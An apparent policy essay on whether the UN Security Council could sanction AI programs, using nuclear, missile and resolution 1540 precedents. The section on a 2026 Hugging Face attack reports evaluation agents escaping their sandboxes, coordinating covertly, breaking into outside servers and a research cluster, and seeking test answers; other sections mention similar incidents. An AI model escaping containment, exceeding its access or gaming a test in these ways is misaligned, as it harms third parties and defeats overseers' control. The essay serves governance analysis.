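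In both cases, the Council justified its measures by what the missiles might carry. In resolution 1540 of 2004, it had affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, "as well as their means of delivery", is a threat to international peace and security. It repeated this in resolution 1695 of 2006, on North Korea's missiles. The Council could therefore point to a general finding of the kind Article 39 requires, although no treaty on missiles existed.

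The Council also used an existing technical definition in its sanctions on both countries. It came from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of exporting countries that keeps a detailed list of rocket parts and materials its members agree to license. China does not belong to the group but voted for the sanctions. A list of AI chips that exporting governments had drawn up for their own licensing could presumably serve the same purpose.

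### The right to launch satellites

North Korea and Iran both said some of their rockets were for launching satellites. A satellite launcher needs much the same engines, stages and guidance as a long-range missile, although a warhead must also survive its return through the atmosphere. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves space open to all states without discrimination. North Korea joined it in March 2009, a month before launching what it called a communications satellite.

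The Council's 2006 ban covered the launch of "a ballistic missile", so North Korea could argue that a satellite launcher was not a ballistic missile. In June 2009, after a second nuclear test, resolution 1874 forbade "any launch" that used ballistic missile technology. The Council adopted similar wording for Iran a year later.

The Council thus denied two countries a freedom that a treaty gives to all, much as it had with Iranian enrichment. Article 103 of the Charter probably allowed both restrictions. In 1992 the International Court of Justice relied on that article, at least provisionally, when Libya invoked an aviation treaty to resist the Council's demand for two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing.

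As part of the 2015 nuclear deal, the Council weakened its ban on Iranian missile work. Resolution 2231 only "called upon" Iran not to work on missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons". This made the ban a request, and the word "designed" made it depend on the builders' intent rather than the missile's capability. Iran replied that it had no nuclear weapons and had therefore designed no missiles to carry them. When it tested missiles in 2016, the United States, Britain, France and Germany called the launches "inconsistent with" the resolution but avoided the word "violation". The request expired in October 2023. If the older sanctions returned in September 2025, as the UN Secretariat believes, the outright ban returned with them.

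Drafters of an AI rule would face a similar choice of words. If the rule covered only models designed for weapons work, the developer of a general-purpose model could nearly always say that nobody designed it for that purpose. A rule covering any model capable of such work would be harder to evade, but someone would have to test the model.

### How far the missile bans depended on the nuclear rule

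The Council has banned missile programs only in countries where weapons of mass destruction were also a concern. It has taken no action against the ballistic missiles of South Korea or Saudi Arabia. In 1998 it called upon India and Pakistan to stop developing missiles, but only those that could deliver nuclear weapons. The broadest ban applied to Iraq, which the Council ordered in 1991 to give up every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometers, whatever its purpose, but this ban was part of a wider order to dismantle Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

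The missile bans therefore rested mostly on concern about nuclear weapons, and much less on the NPT, which does not mention missiles. When the Council adopted resolution 1695, North Korea claimed to have left the treaty and had not yet tested a nuclear device. Its launches had broken a promise to suspend missile tests, but that promise was voluntary.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a treaty must first define the forbidden program. It is consistent with a weaker version of the claim, that the Council extends its bans from weapons that governments already agree are dangerous to technologies that support those weapons. On that basis, the Council could forbid a country under sanctions from using AI to design warheads or pathogens. But the missile cases offer no precedent for treating a highly capable AI model as a threat in itself.

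Nor did the bans stop either missile program. North Korea kept launching missiles, and Iran fired hundreds at Israel in June 2025.

### A criminal law for every country

The Council has also imposed rules on every state at once. On 28 September 2001, after the 11 September attacks, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which required every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism, deny terrorists safe haven, freeze their assets, and report to a new committee within 90 days. *Taking stock* (Musmeci 2023) describes most of the resolution's main provisions as general measures that the Council imposed unilaterally on all states.

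The General Assembly had adopted a convention against terrorist financing in 1999, but only four states had ratified it by September 2001, so it was not yet in force. The Council made several of the convention's main duties binding on all states, including those that had declined to sign it. It did not define terrorism, a term states had argued about for decades. Each government could therefore apply its own definition, and some used the resolution to justify laws against their political opponents. The lack of an agreed definition of dangerous AI would likewise not prevent a resolution, but it could make one easy to abuse.

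Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004. In September 2003 President George W. Bush had told the General Assembly that the United States wanted the Council to criminalize the spread of weapons of mass destruction by non-state actors. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the permanent members then discussed an American draft among themselves for months before opening the debate to the elected members. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had different memberships and provisions, as the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains, and private manufacturers, shippers and brokers were playing a growing part in the trade. The NPT forbids most governments to build nuclear weapons but barely covers private sales of the parts. In February 2004 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed on television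 to having sold nuclear technology abroad.

The text, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *United Nations Security Council* (2026), contains three main obligations, each introduced by "decides":

1. States must not support non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.
2. States must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, to attempt them, or to assist or finance them.
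3. States must control the related materials at home. They must keep account of them, guard them physically, police their borders and license exports, with penalties for violations.

In other, softer parts, the Council "calls upon" states to send a first report within six months and, when necessary, to draw up lists of controlled goods. Governments that lack the money or expertise can ask others for help. A committee of all fifteen Council members reviews progress. The Council first created it for two years and has repeatedly extended its mandate, most recently in 2022 for ten years.

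### Why the permanent members agreed

Resolution 1540 required very little of the states that wrote it. The permanent members already had export controls and laws on dangerous materials. A footnote defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned, so a government's weapons laboratories and contractors fall outside the main prohibition. Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution alters rights and obligations under the NPT or the chemical and biological weapons treaties, so the five permanent members kept their status as nuclear-weapon states.

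They also shared an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists, and the resolution accused no particular government. The United States removed an early provision of its own on intercepting ships after China objected. The final text calls on states to cooperate against trafficking only as far as their own laws and international law allow.

Countries have been slow to implement resolution 1540 of 2004. In resolution 1977 of 2011, the Council noted that some had still not sent their first report, and it called full implementation "a long-term task". The resolution's effect is hard to judge, because no terrorist group had exploded a nuclear weapon before 2004 and none has since.

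### Whether the Council may make laws

According to Chatham House, the Council had used Chapter VII only against particular situations or conduct, except in resolutions 1373 and 1540. Lawyers call these two resolutions legislative because they work like statutes. Duijzentkunst (2008), in *Interpretation of legislative Security Council resolutions*, points to obligations that are general and abstract, with no limit in place or time. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, applies a similar test and counts four such resolutions up to 2005. The other two protected peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court.

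The objection is that states normally take on international obligations by consenting to them. If the Council can legislate, fifteen governments can bind all the others without their consent. Repealing such a law takes another resolution, so any of the five permanent members could use its veto to keep the law in force indefinitely.

SIPRI reports that at an open meeting on 22 April 2004, before the Council adopted resolution 1540, most delegations thought the subject important, but most also had reservations about the Council legislating. *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) lists Algeria, Pakistan, India, Switzerland, Iran, Egypt, Mexico, South Korea and Nepal among the states that spoke or wrote about this concern. The United States, Russia, France and China largely ignored it. Britain answered that the resolution was only a cooperative way to strengthen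 existing treaties, not legislation.

The British answer is hard to accept, since telling every country to pass a criminal law is legislating in any ordinary sense. A better reply is that Article 39 of the Charter does not require a threat to the peace to come from one particular country, Article 41 does not limit the Council to measures against one, and UN members consented in advance when they accepted Article 25. Talmon broadly accepts this reasoning, though he limits the power to matters of peace and security. Wang rejects the idea that the Council has become a legislature and considers these resolutions a misuse of its powers, but still thinks states must obey them.

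The objection has had more force in politics than in law. Algeria and Pakistan, both Council members in April 2004, voted for the resolution they had criticized. Marschik (2005) observes in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that governments had accepted resolution 1373 more readily. That was probably because it came within weeks of the September 11 attacks and looked like an exception; the second resolution made legislating look like a regular Council practice.

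Wang thinks the Council learned from this reaction and has largely avoided legislating in the past decade. It last legislated on a large scale in 2014 and 2017, in resolutions on people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. These resolutions require states to prosecute such people and to collect airline passenger data. The objection still comes up when the Council discusses technology. In a 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt warned against using the Council as "a legislative body", according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026).

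### What a similar resolution on AI could require

During the Council's debate in September 2025, Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, suggested a framework for AI inspired by resolution 1540, Morocco World News reported. Security Council Report describes the proposal as aimed at AI capabilities held by non-state actors and terrorist groups.

Two academics have made more detailed proposals. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, wants the Council to widen resolution 1540 to cover explicitly AI's influence on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, focuses more on AI-enabled weapons such as autonomous drones. She proposes either amending resolution 1540 or adopting a new resolution under which states would also control access to cloud computing for training AI. Amending resolution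 1540 would build on duties governments already understand but could stretch it beyond its purpose. A new resolution would fit the technology better but could take years to negotiate.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supplies some of the technical content. It argues that rival powers have a common interest in keeping dangerous AI from "rogue actors", as they did with nuclear material. It proposes that states make sure AI chips go to legitimate users, build safeguards into the models themselves, and protect research and model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

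These ideas fit the structure of resolution 1540 fairly closely.

| Duty in resolution 1540 | Possible duty for AI |
|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors seeking the weapons | Give armed groups no models or computing power for attacks |
| Make private weapons work a crime | Make it a crime to steal, train or use a model for mass-casualty attacks |
| Account for and guard materials | Record who holds large stocks of AI chips, and secure the weights of the most capable models |
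| Control exports | License exports of chips and transfers of weights, including over the internet |
| Report to a committee | Report on the laws passed and how the state enforces them |

Resolution 1540 may already cover some AI systems. Punzi thinks an autonomous system built to deliver a weapon of mass destruction counts as a "means of delivery", which the resolution defines as including unmanned systems "specially designed for such use". Nicolini disagrees, arguing that AI improves delivery systems but is not one itself. Both can be right, since the definition covers a drone built to spread a nerve agent, whatever software it runs, but not a chatbot that helps someone plan the attack.

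Both authors also think the resolution misses dual-use AI, meaning AI with peaceful as well as harmful uses, but they may underestimate it. The resolution's definition of "related materials" includes technology on national control lists that "could be used" to design or produce the weapons. A government that put the weights of a powerful biology model on its control list would arguably have to secure them under the existing text. But each government decides what goes on its list, so the Council would need a new resolution to extend this duty to all governments.

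The duty to secure weights would be the hardest to agree on. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and China would be unlikely to vote to make this illegal. American companies publish some too. The Council could limit the duty to models above some level of danger, but it would then have to define that level. A theft would also be harder to reverse than with nuclear material, because police can sometimes recover stolen uranium but cannot recover every copy of a file. Nicolini notes that people can copy and send a model anywhere at very little cost, so one badly protected copy could undo the work of every other country.

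Criminal law would be easier, because most governments already punish people who try to make biological weapons, and few would defend a right to use AI to make them. But the permanent members might still not agree to a resolution. Security Council Report notes that Russia doubts whether AI as a general subject belongs in the Council, and that the United States opposes more centralized international governance of it.

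### Why it would not restrain a government's own program

A resolution on this model would leave the permanent members free to develop military AI and the most capable models they can build. Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor excludes companies acting under a state's lawful authority. If an AI resolution copied that wording, a frontier developer with a government license or contract could argue that the prohibitions did not apply to it. Even under a broader definition, the developer's own government would write the rules, inspect the company and report on the results. A government that wanted its developers to move faster could write lenient rules and still comply with the resolution.

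A general rule is harder to pass when it affects a permanent member's own weapons. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a resolution on nuclear weapons in space, which Wang discusses. The draft recalled the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing such weapons in orbit and asked states not to develop them for that purpose. The United States suspected Russia of working on such a weapon. Thirteen members voted for the draft and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, even though the treaty already bound Russia and the draft contained no sanctions.

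A resolution on AI could still give the Council a basis for acting against a smaller country that sheltered criminal developers or let armed groups rent its data centers. The Council said in resolution 1540 that it intended to monitor implementation and take "further decisions" if necessary. But it has so far not sanctioned any country solely for failing to carry out that resolution.

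## Frontier AI before the Security Council in 2026

The Security Council had been discussing AI for two years when Morocco suggested a framework based on resolution 1540. Britain convened the first formal meeting in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. At the first, Secretary-General António Guterres worried about hate speech and disinformation, as the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records. At the second, on AI in armed conflict, Russia warned against rules led by the West, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*.

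South Korea's debate in September 2025 came closer to the question of dangerous programs. The transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), includes a briefing by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist. He told members that "misuse or careless use" of frontier AI by a single country or company could cause widespread disruption, and that nobody knew how to control the most advanced systems reliably. He asked governments to plan for a loss of human control even if they thought it improbable, and he returned a year later with an example.

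### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. The agents were supposed to stay offline, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they exploited weaknesses in the company's internal systems to reach the internet and to leave one another messages sharing discoveries and dividing up work.

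The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks that came up on the agents' message board were among those 198. From 10 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. They took control of servers there and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The agents then went back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. Most of them already had the correct answers but had misjudged how OpenAI would grade the test, and none of these actions improved their scores.

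OpenAI's security staff noticed the activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The company described the incident as a "warning shot" and said the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". That is true of the attack itself, but human decisions had allowed it. OpenAI ran these tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, and the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize what this meant.

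Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and that Anthropic's Claude models had reached real outside systems four times during similar tests. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

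### The meeting of 23 September

On the day of the Australian disclosure, the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting.

France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI gives more people access to dual-use expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry. This tied AI to dangers the Council already treats as threats to the peace, much as the Council had justified its missile bans by what the missiles might carry. The argument was cautious and covered only half of the meeting's subject. It explains why the Council should care about a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen, but not why it should care about AI agents that attack a company when nobody has told them to.

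Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that the agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks, and that they "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He called for licensing of frontier AI. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

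The heads of the two American companies whose agents had caused incidents that summer also spoke. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common testing standards, a duty to report incidents that affect global security, and ways for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments.

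Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, drew a different lesson from the attack on his company. He thought the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning its concentration in a few companies and countries. He asked for more open-source AI and for companies to publish full records of what their agents do. His advice conflicts with any plan to restrict access to the most capable models, and several governments would find it attractive for that reason.

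These requests mostly concerned definitions, tests and reports rather than penalties. The IAEA had done the same kind of groundwork for the Council on Iran.

### Where the permanent members stand

The United States objected to the direction of the discussion. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. He added that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He had already rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI at the 2025 debate, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

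Russia's deputy representative reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He said the first task was to keep AI under human control, but that each state should decide on the controls for itself. He also said any international dialogue should take place between governments and proceed by consensus. On that view, the Council should not set limits on anyone's AI program.

Unlike the United States, China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, spent much of his statement defending every country's right to choose its own AI technology. He criticized exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, presumably meaning the United States and its allies, and encouraged open-source development. He did call for firm action against terrorists and criminal gangs that misuse AI, and for better emergency response and cooperation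 across borders, according to Xinhua's fuller account of his speech. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China had proposed.

France and Britain were the most willing to regulate, though neither's position amounted to support for sanctions. Barrot urged states to write rules together within the UN and said AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks. The British foreign secretary said governments had to make sure that AI was safe and that AI companies were transparent.

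The Council returned to technology on 24 November, in a debate mainly about drones, AI targeting and disinformation in war. Guterres told members they had "a special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilizing international peace, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). An informal group of experts on technology, peace and security had met for the first time six days earlier. In Geneva, about 100 countries had just failed to secure negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

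At that debate, Fu said the world must protect "the legitimate rights of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes" and avoid stretching national security too far (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). The wording is close to Article IV of the NPT. Iran relied on that article when the Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium, but China still voted for the order. China's support for a right to peaceful technology would probably not decide its vote on a particular country, but the target could cite that right in its defense.

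The American position also leaves some room for sanctions, because a government can refuse to let an international body regulate AI and still ask the Council to punish a particular adversary. The United States has pressed for UN sanctions on North Korea for twenty years while resisting many international limits on its own conduct.

### A threat to the peace, but from whom

*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a paper from the Center on International Cooperation, says the implications of AI for finding a threat to the peace under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". One of its main points is that governments designed the Council to respond to identifiable actors whose conduct can be attributed to them, while AI often involves private companies and systems that outsiders cannot easily observe. The paper deals mostly with AI in armed conflict, but this point also applies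 to the Hugging Face attack.

Taken alone, the July attack would be hard to call a threat to international peace. One American company's AI agents broke into another American company, and nobody was hurt. The case for the Australian breach is somewhat stronger, because it crossed a border and reached a government's data. The Council has enough discretion to call either one a threat, but its members would need to explain why these intrusions were worse than the many cyberattacks for which it has imposed no sanctions.

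A stronger argument would start from the abilities revealed in the attack, which OpenAI says many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match. The Council could find that AI agents operating outside human control are a threat to the peace wherever they come from, much as it did for weapons of mass destruction in resolution 1540. The finding would impose nothing by itself, but members could cite it in a later case.

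The United States could reply that the danger has passed, since OpenAI has quarantined the model that drove the attack. In 2011, Russia made a similar argument about Syria's bombed reactor. The argument would be weaker here, because OpenAI expects others to build systems capable of similar attacks.

It is less clear whom the Council would act against. The obvious candidates are the state, the company and the system.

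Under the usual rules of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a company's conduct counts as the state's only in limited circumstances, such as when the state directs or controls it. Nothing suggests that the American government directed these agents. But the Council doesn't have to prove state responsibility before acting under Article 39, and it could order a government to supervise its developers more closely.

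The Security Council has frozen the assets of many companies that worked on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear and missile programs. It could do the same to an AI developer and order every country to refuse the company chips and computing power. The Council could do this without finding that the developer's government had done wrong. It would still need that government's cooperation, because most of the company's offices, bank accounts and data centers would be on that government's territory.

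An AI model has no bank account or passport, so any measure aimed at it would in practice fall on the people who run it and the machines it runs on.

A criminal case would also have to address intent. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only when someone "knowingly" does it, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. Intent matters less to the Council, because its sanctions are preventive and don't require proof of a guilty mind, but it still matters a good deal politically. A company that reports its own accident and publishes an investigation looks very different from Iran, which concealed its work, or North Korea, which defied a warning. An AI program would probably resemble those cases only if a government let the same thing happen again after a warning. The Council could issue such a warning under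 Article 40, for example by demanding that a developer suspend a type of test.

The July intrusion was easy to attribute because OpenAI admitted its role. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI then took five more weeks to publish its full account, while executives at other AI companies asked for details, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports. If a developer kept quiet, or if thieves were running a stolen copy of a model, the victim might never learn whether a government, a criminal gang or nobody had ordered the attack.

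The Center on International Cooperation thinks the Council should clarify how AI relates to Article 39, but doubts that the Council could create a special body for AI, because the permanent members don't agree enough. It puts more hope in the Council's debates. It argues that by repeating phrases such as "meaningful human control", states help build customary law that a treaty might later adopt. This may be happening with the military use of AI, where China and others say that humans must make the final decision. Repeated American statements rejecting global governance are evidence against a similar trend toward limits on developing frontier models.

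### Where the most capable systems are

At the 2025 debate, the computer scientist Yejin Choi told the Council that "a mere handful" of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. Published counts attribute most notable models to the United States and China. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* credits American institutions with 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese institutions with 15 and European ones with three. Computing capacity was even more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) puts about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States and 15 percent in China as of March 2025. These shares are rough because the dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers. Both sets of figures are also old for such a fast-moving field.

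The Stanford report found that by the end of 2024 the best Chinese models had nearly caught up with the best American ones on some widely used tests. Britain and France also have important developers. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and Mistral in Paris.

Countries outside the P5 have less AI computing capacity, but some are investing to get more. In May 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt computing center in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. Such a center is hard to assign to one country because the land and much of the money are Emirati, while the chips and the main customer are American.

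### Counting the votes

A sanctions resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto. The tallies below are hypothetical votes on an embargo on chips and computing power for an AI program that the sponsors consider dangerous. Most of them assume more support than the sponsors would probably get.

| Location of the program | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | United States | none | fails |
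| China | 12 | China, Russia | 1 | fails |
| Outside the P5, protector votes no | 13 | the protector | 1 | fails |
| Outside the P5, protector abstains | 13 | none | 2 | passes |
| Outside the P5, no protector | 9 | none | 6 | passes |

In the first row, every other Council member, including America's closest allies, opposes the American program, but the US veto still blocks the resolution. China could also block a resolution against its own program without Russia's help. A treaty wouldn't change either result.

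For a program outside the P5, the outcome can depend on the ten elected members. The sponsors need four of their votes if all five permanent members vote yes, and six if Russia and China abstain. A group of elected members that dislikes American or Chinese dominance of AI could therefore defeat a resolution that no permanent member opposes. Many of them might see an embargo on a latecomer as an attempt by the leading countries to stay ahead. Pakistan's representative took a similar view when the Council condemned his country's nuclear tests in 1998.

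The third and fourth rows differ only in the protector's vote, which decides the result. China's votes on North Korea showed that a protector's past behavior is an imperfect guide to what it will do. With AI, a permanent member might also have commercial reasons to protect a program. The United States would hardly support an embargo that shut down an American company's data center in the Gulf, though it could pressure the company directly and might not need the Council. China might object if sanctions treated the use of a freely downloadable Chinese model as evidence of danger.

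Disputes unrelated to AI could also decide the vote, as the war in Ukraine has decided votes on North Korea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* describes the Security Council as paralyzed over the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine.

The Council can therefore act only against programs that are probably not the most advanced. Sanctions on them would be of little use unless programs behind the frontier were also dangerous. If OpenAI is right about how quickly others will catch up, an isolated government could soon run agents as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face, and the Council might well agree to sanction it. An embargo could limit how many copies of a model the government could run, but it could not take back a model it had already downloaded.

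### A channel for incidents between Washington and Beijing

The two leading AI powers can each veto Security Council measures against themselves, so limits on their programs would need their consent. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for AI incidents, a deal the Center on International Cooperation describes as narrow.

Both governments have reason to want a channel. If the July agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might reasonably have suspected an American intelligence agency. A quick message from Washington could have made that suspicion less likely to turn into a crisis, provided that China believed it. But Washington could not have sent the message before 20 July, because it would have relied on a report from OpenAI, which had not yet worked out what had happened.

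The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the NPT together while each aimed thousands of warheads at the other. In September 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and eight months later they signed their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles and defenses against them. Rivals can cooperate when they fear the same thing, and an AI system that escapes its developer's control could harm both the United States and China. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

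But AI lacks two conditions that helped nuclear agreements work. By 1972 each superpower could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither had to trust the other's word. Satellites cannot count training runs or inspect models, and both Bengio and Amodei told the Council that verification still needed work. The NPT also protected a lead that the nuclear powers already had, whereas the United States and China are still competing for a lead in AI. Each may fear falling behind more than it fears an accident. Kratsios's refusal to consider a pause suggests that the American government felt this way in September.

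Bengio told the Council that the race is "the product of choices", and that companies which say they would slow down if they could are able to. Any single company can slow down, but one that does so alone loses ground to competitors that don't. Companies and governments would find restraint much easier to choose if they could see others choosing it too.

Shared fear seems more likely to lead the two governments to act together against third parties than to restrict their own programs. China already calls for action against terrorists who misuse AI, and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would require neither country to give up much. The same kind of common interest led the Council to adopt resolution 1540 and, for about a decade, to sanction North Korea unanimously. It never led any permanent member to accept sanctions on its own weapons.

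## Attempts to define a prohibited AI program

A sanctions resolution has to state what the target country must stop doing, even if no permanent member would defend that country. For AI, the Security Council would have to choose among several proposed definitions of a prohibited program, most of which their proposers consider incomplete.

### What inspectors count in a nuclear program

Nuclear inspectors plan their work around the *significant quantity*. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The amount is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten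 and eleven significant quantities, which is the basis for the estimate of ten weapons.

The agency combines these amounts with an estimate of how quickly a state could turn the material into metal bomb parts. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, so inspectors need to check plutonium far more often.

The method works because the material is physical. At a processing plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. They can weigh containers, send samples to a laboratory, seal doors and swab surfaces for traces. Operators can cheat, and the IAEA's glossary lists tricks such as installing dummy fuel or borrowing material from another site during an inspection. But a kilogram of plutonium can't be in two places, so stealing it always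 creates a shortage somewhere, whereas copying an AI model's weights leaves the original unchanged.

A significant quantity is also not a legal limit, since a party to the NPT can lawfully hold many of them if it declares the material and uses it peacefully. The offense is hiding or diverting material, and inspectors use the significant quantity only to decide how closely to look. Several of the AI proposals, by contrast, would make exceeding a numerical threshold the offense.

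### Rewriting the order to Iran

In resolution 1737 the Council ordered Iran to suspend "all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, including research and development", along with its heavy-water projects, and gave the IAEA the job of verifying this. An AI order with the same structure might read:

> State X shall suspend all frontier AI training and related research, and all work on data centers intended for such training, subject to verification by an agency to be named.

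| Order to Iran | AI version | What the AI wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| enrichment-related activities | frontier AI training | which models count, and which stages of training |
| research and development | related research | which work on algorithms, data and chips |
| heavy-water projects | data centers intended for training | how to tell them from data centers that serve customers |
| verification by the IAEA | an agency to be named | who has the access and the methods |

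Uranium enrichment is a single physical process, whatever its purpose, but AI training can involve several stages. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then reward it for completing tasks (reinforcement learning), and their customers may adjust it again for their own use. An order that named only pretraining would not restrict the later stages.

"Frontier" is even harder to define because it is relative. A model stops being a frontier model when competitors release better ones, but it is no less dangerous. If State X stayed a year behind the leaders, it could argue that it had never done frontier training, even if its model would have caused alarm a year earlier.

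The wording on research and data centers would apply to many ordinary activities. A university paper on faster training can help any developer who reads it, and a company can use the same chips to train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. A heavy-water reactor has fewer peaceful uses, although Iran claimed some for its own.

### Limits on computation

Defining a prohibited program by the number of calculations used to train it avoids most disputes over wording. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a model above this compute threshold is legal but brings extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

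*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP.

How large an operation is a run of 10^24 FLOP? Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that developers achieve half the peak speed. One chip would therefore need

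10^24 ÷ (4.5 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 4.4 × 10^8 seconds,

or about 14 years. A thousand chips would need five days. At a rental price of $4 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $500,000, which many startups could afford.

Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power outside monitored sites than that of 16 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, because by the same calculation 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

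These times shorten as developers learn to use computation more efficiently. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need an eighth as much after two years, or three halvings.

| Hardware, at half its peak speed | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for an equally capable model two years later |
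|---|---|---|
| 1,000 B200s | 5 days | 15 hours |
| 100 B200s | 51 days | 6 days |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 3 months |

By then, a developer just under the limit could train a model that would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers could legally train an equally capable model after sixteen months. To keep the permitted capability constant, the treaty's members would have to cut the limit to 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP within two years.

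The Epoch AI estimate is uncertain. Its range of five to fourteen months per halving implies a gain of 3 to 28 times over two years. It also relies on models built up to 2023 and barely covers reinforcement learning, so the current rate may well be higher. Scher and colleagues accept that a fixed limit weakens over time, so they would also restrict research on better training methods.

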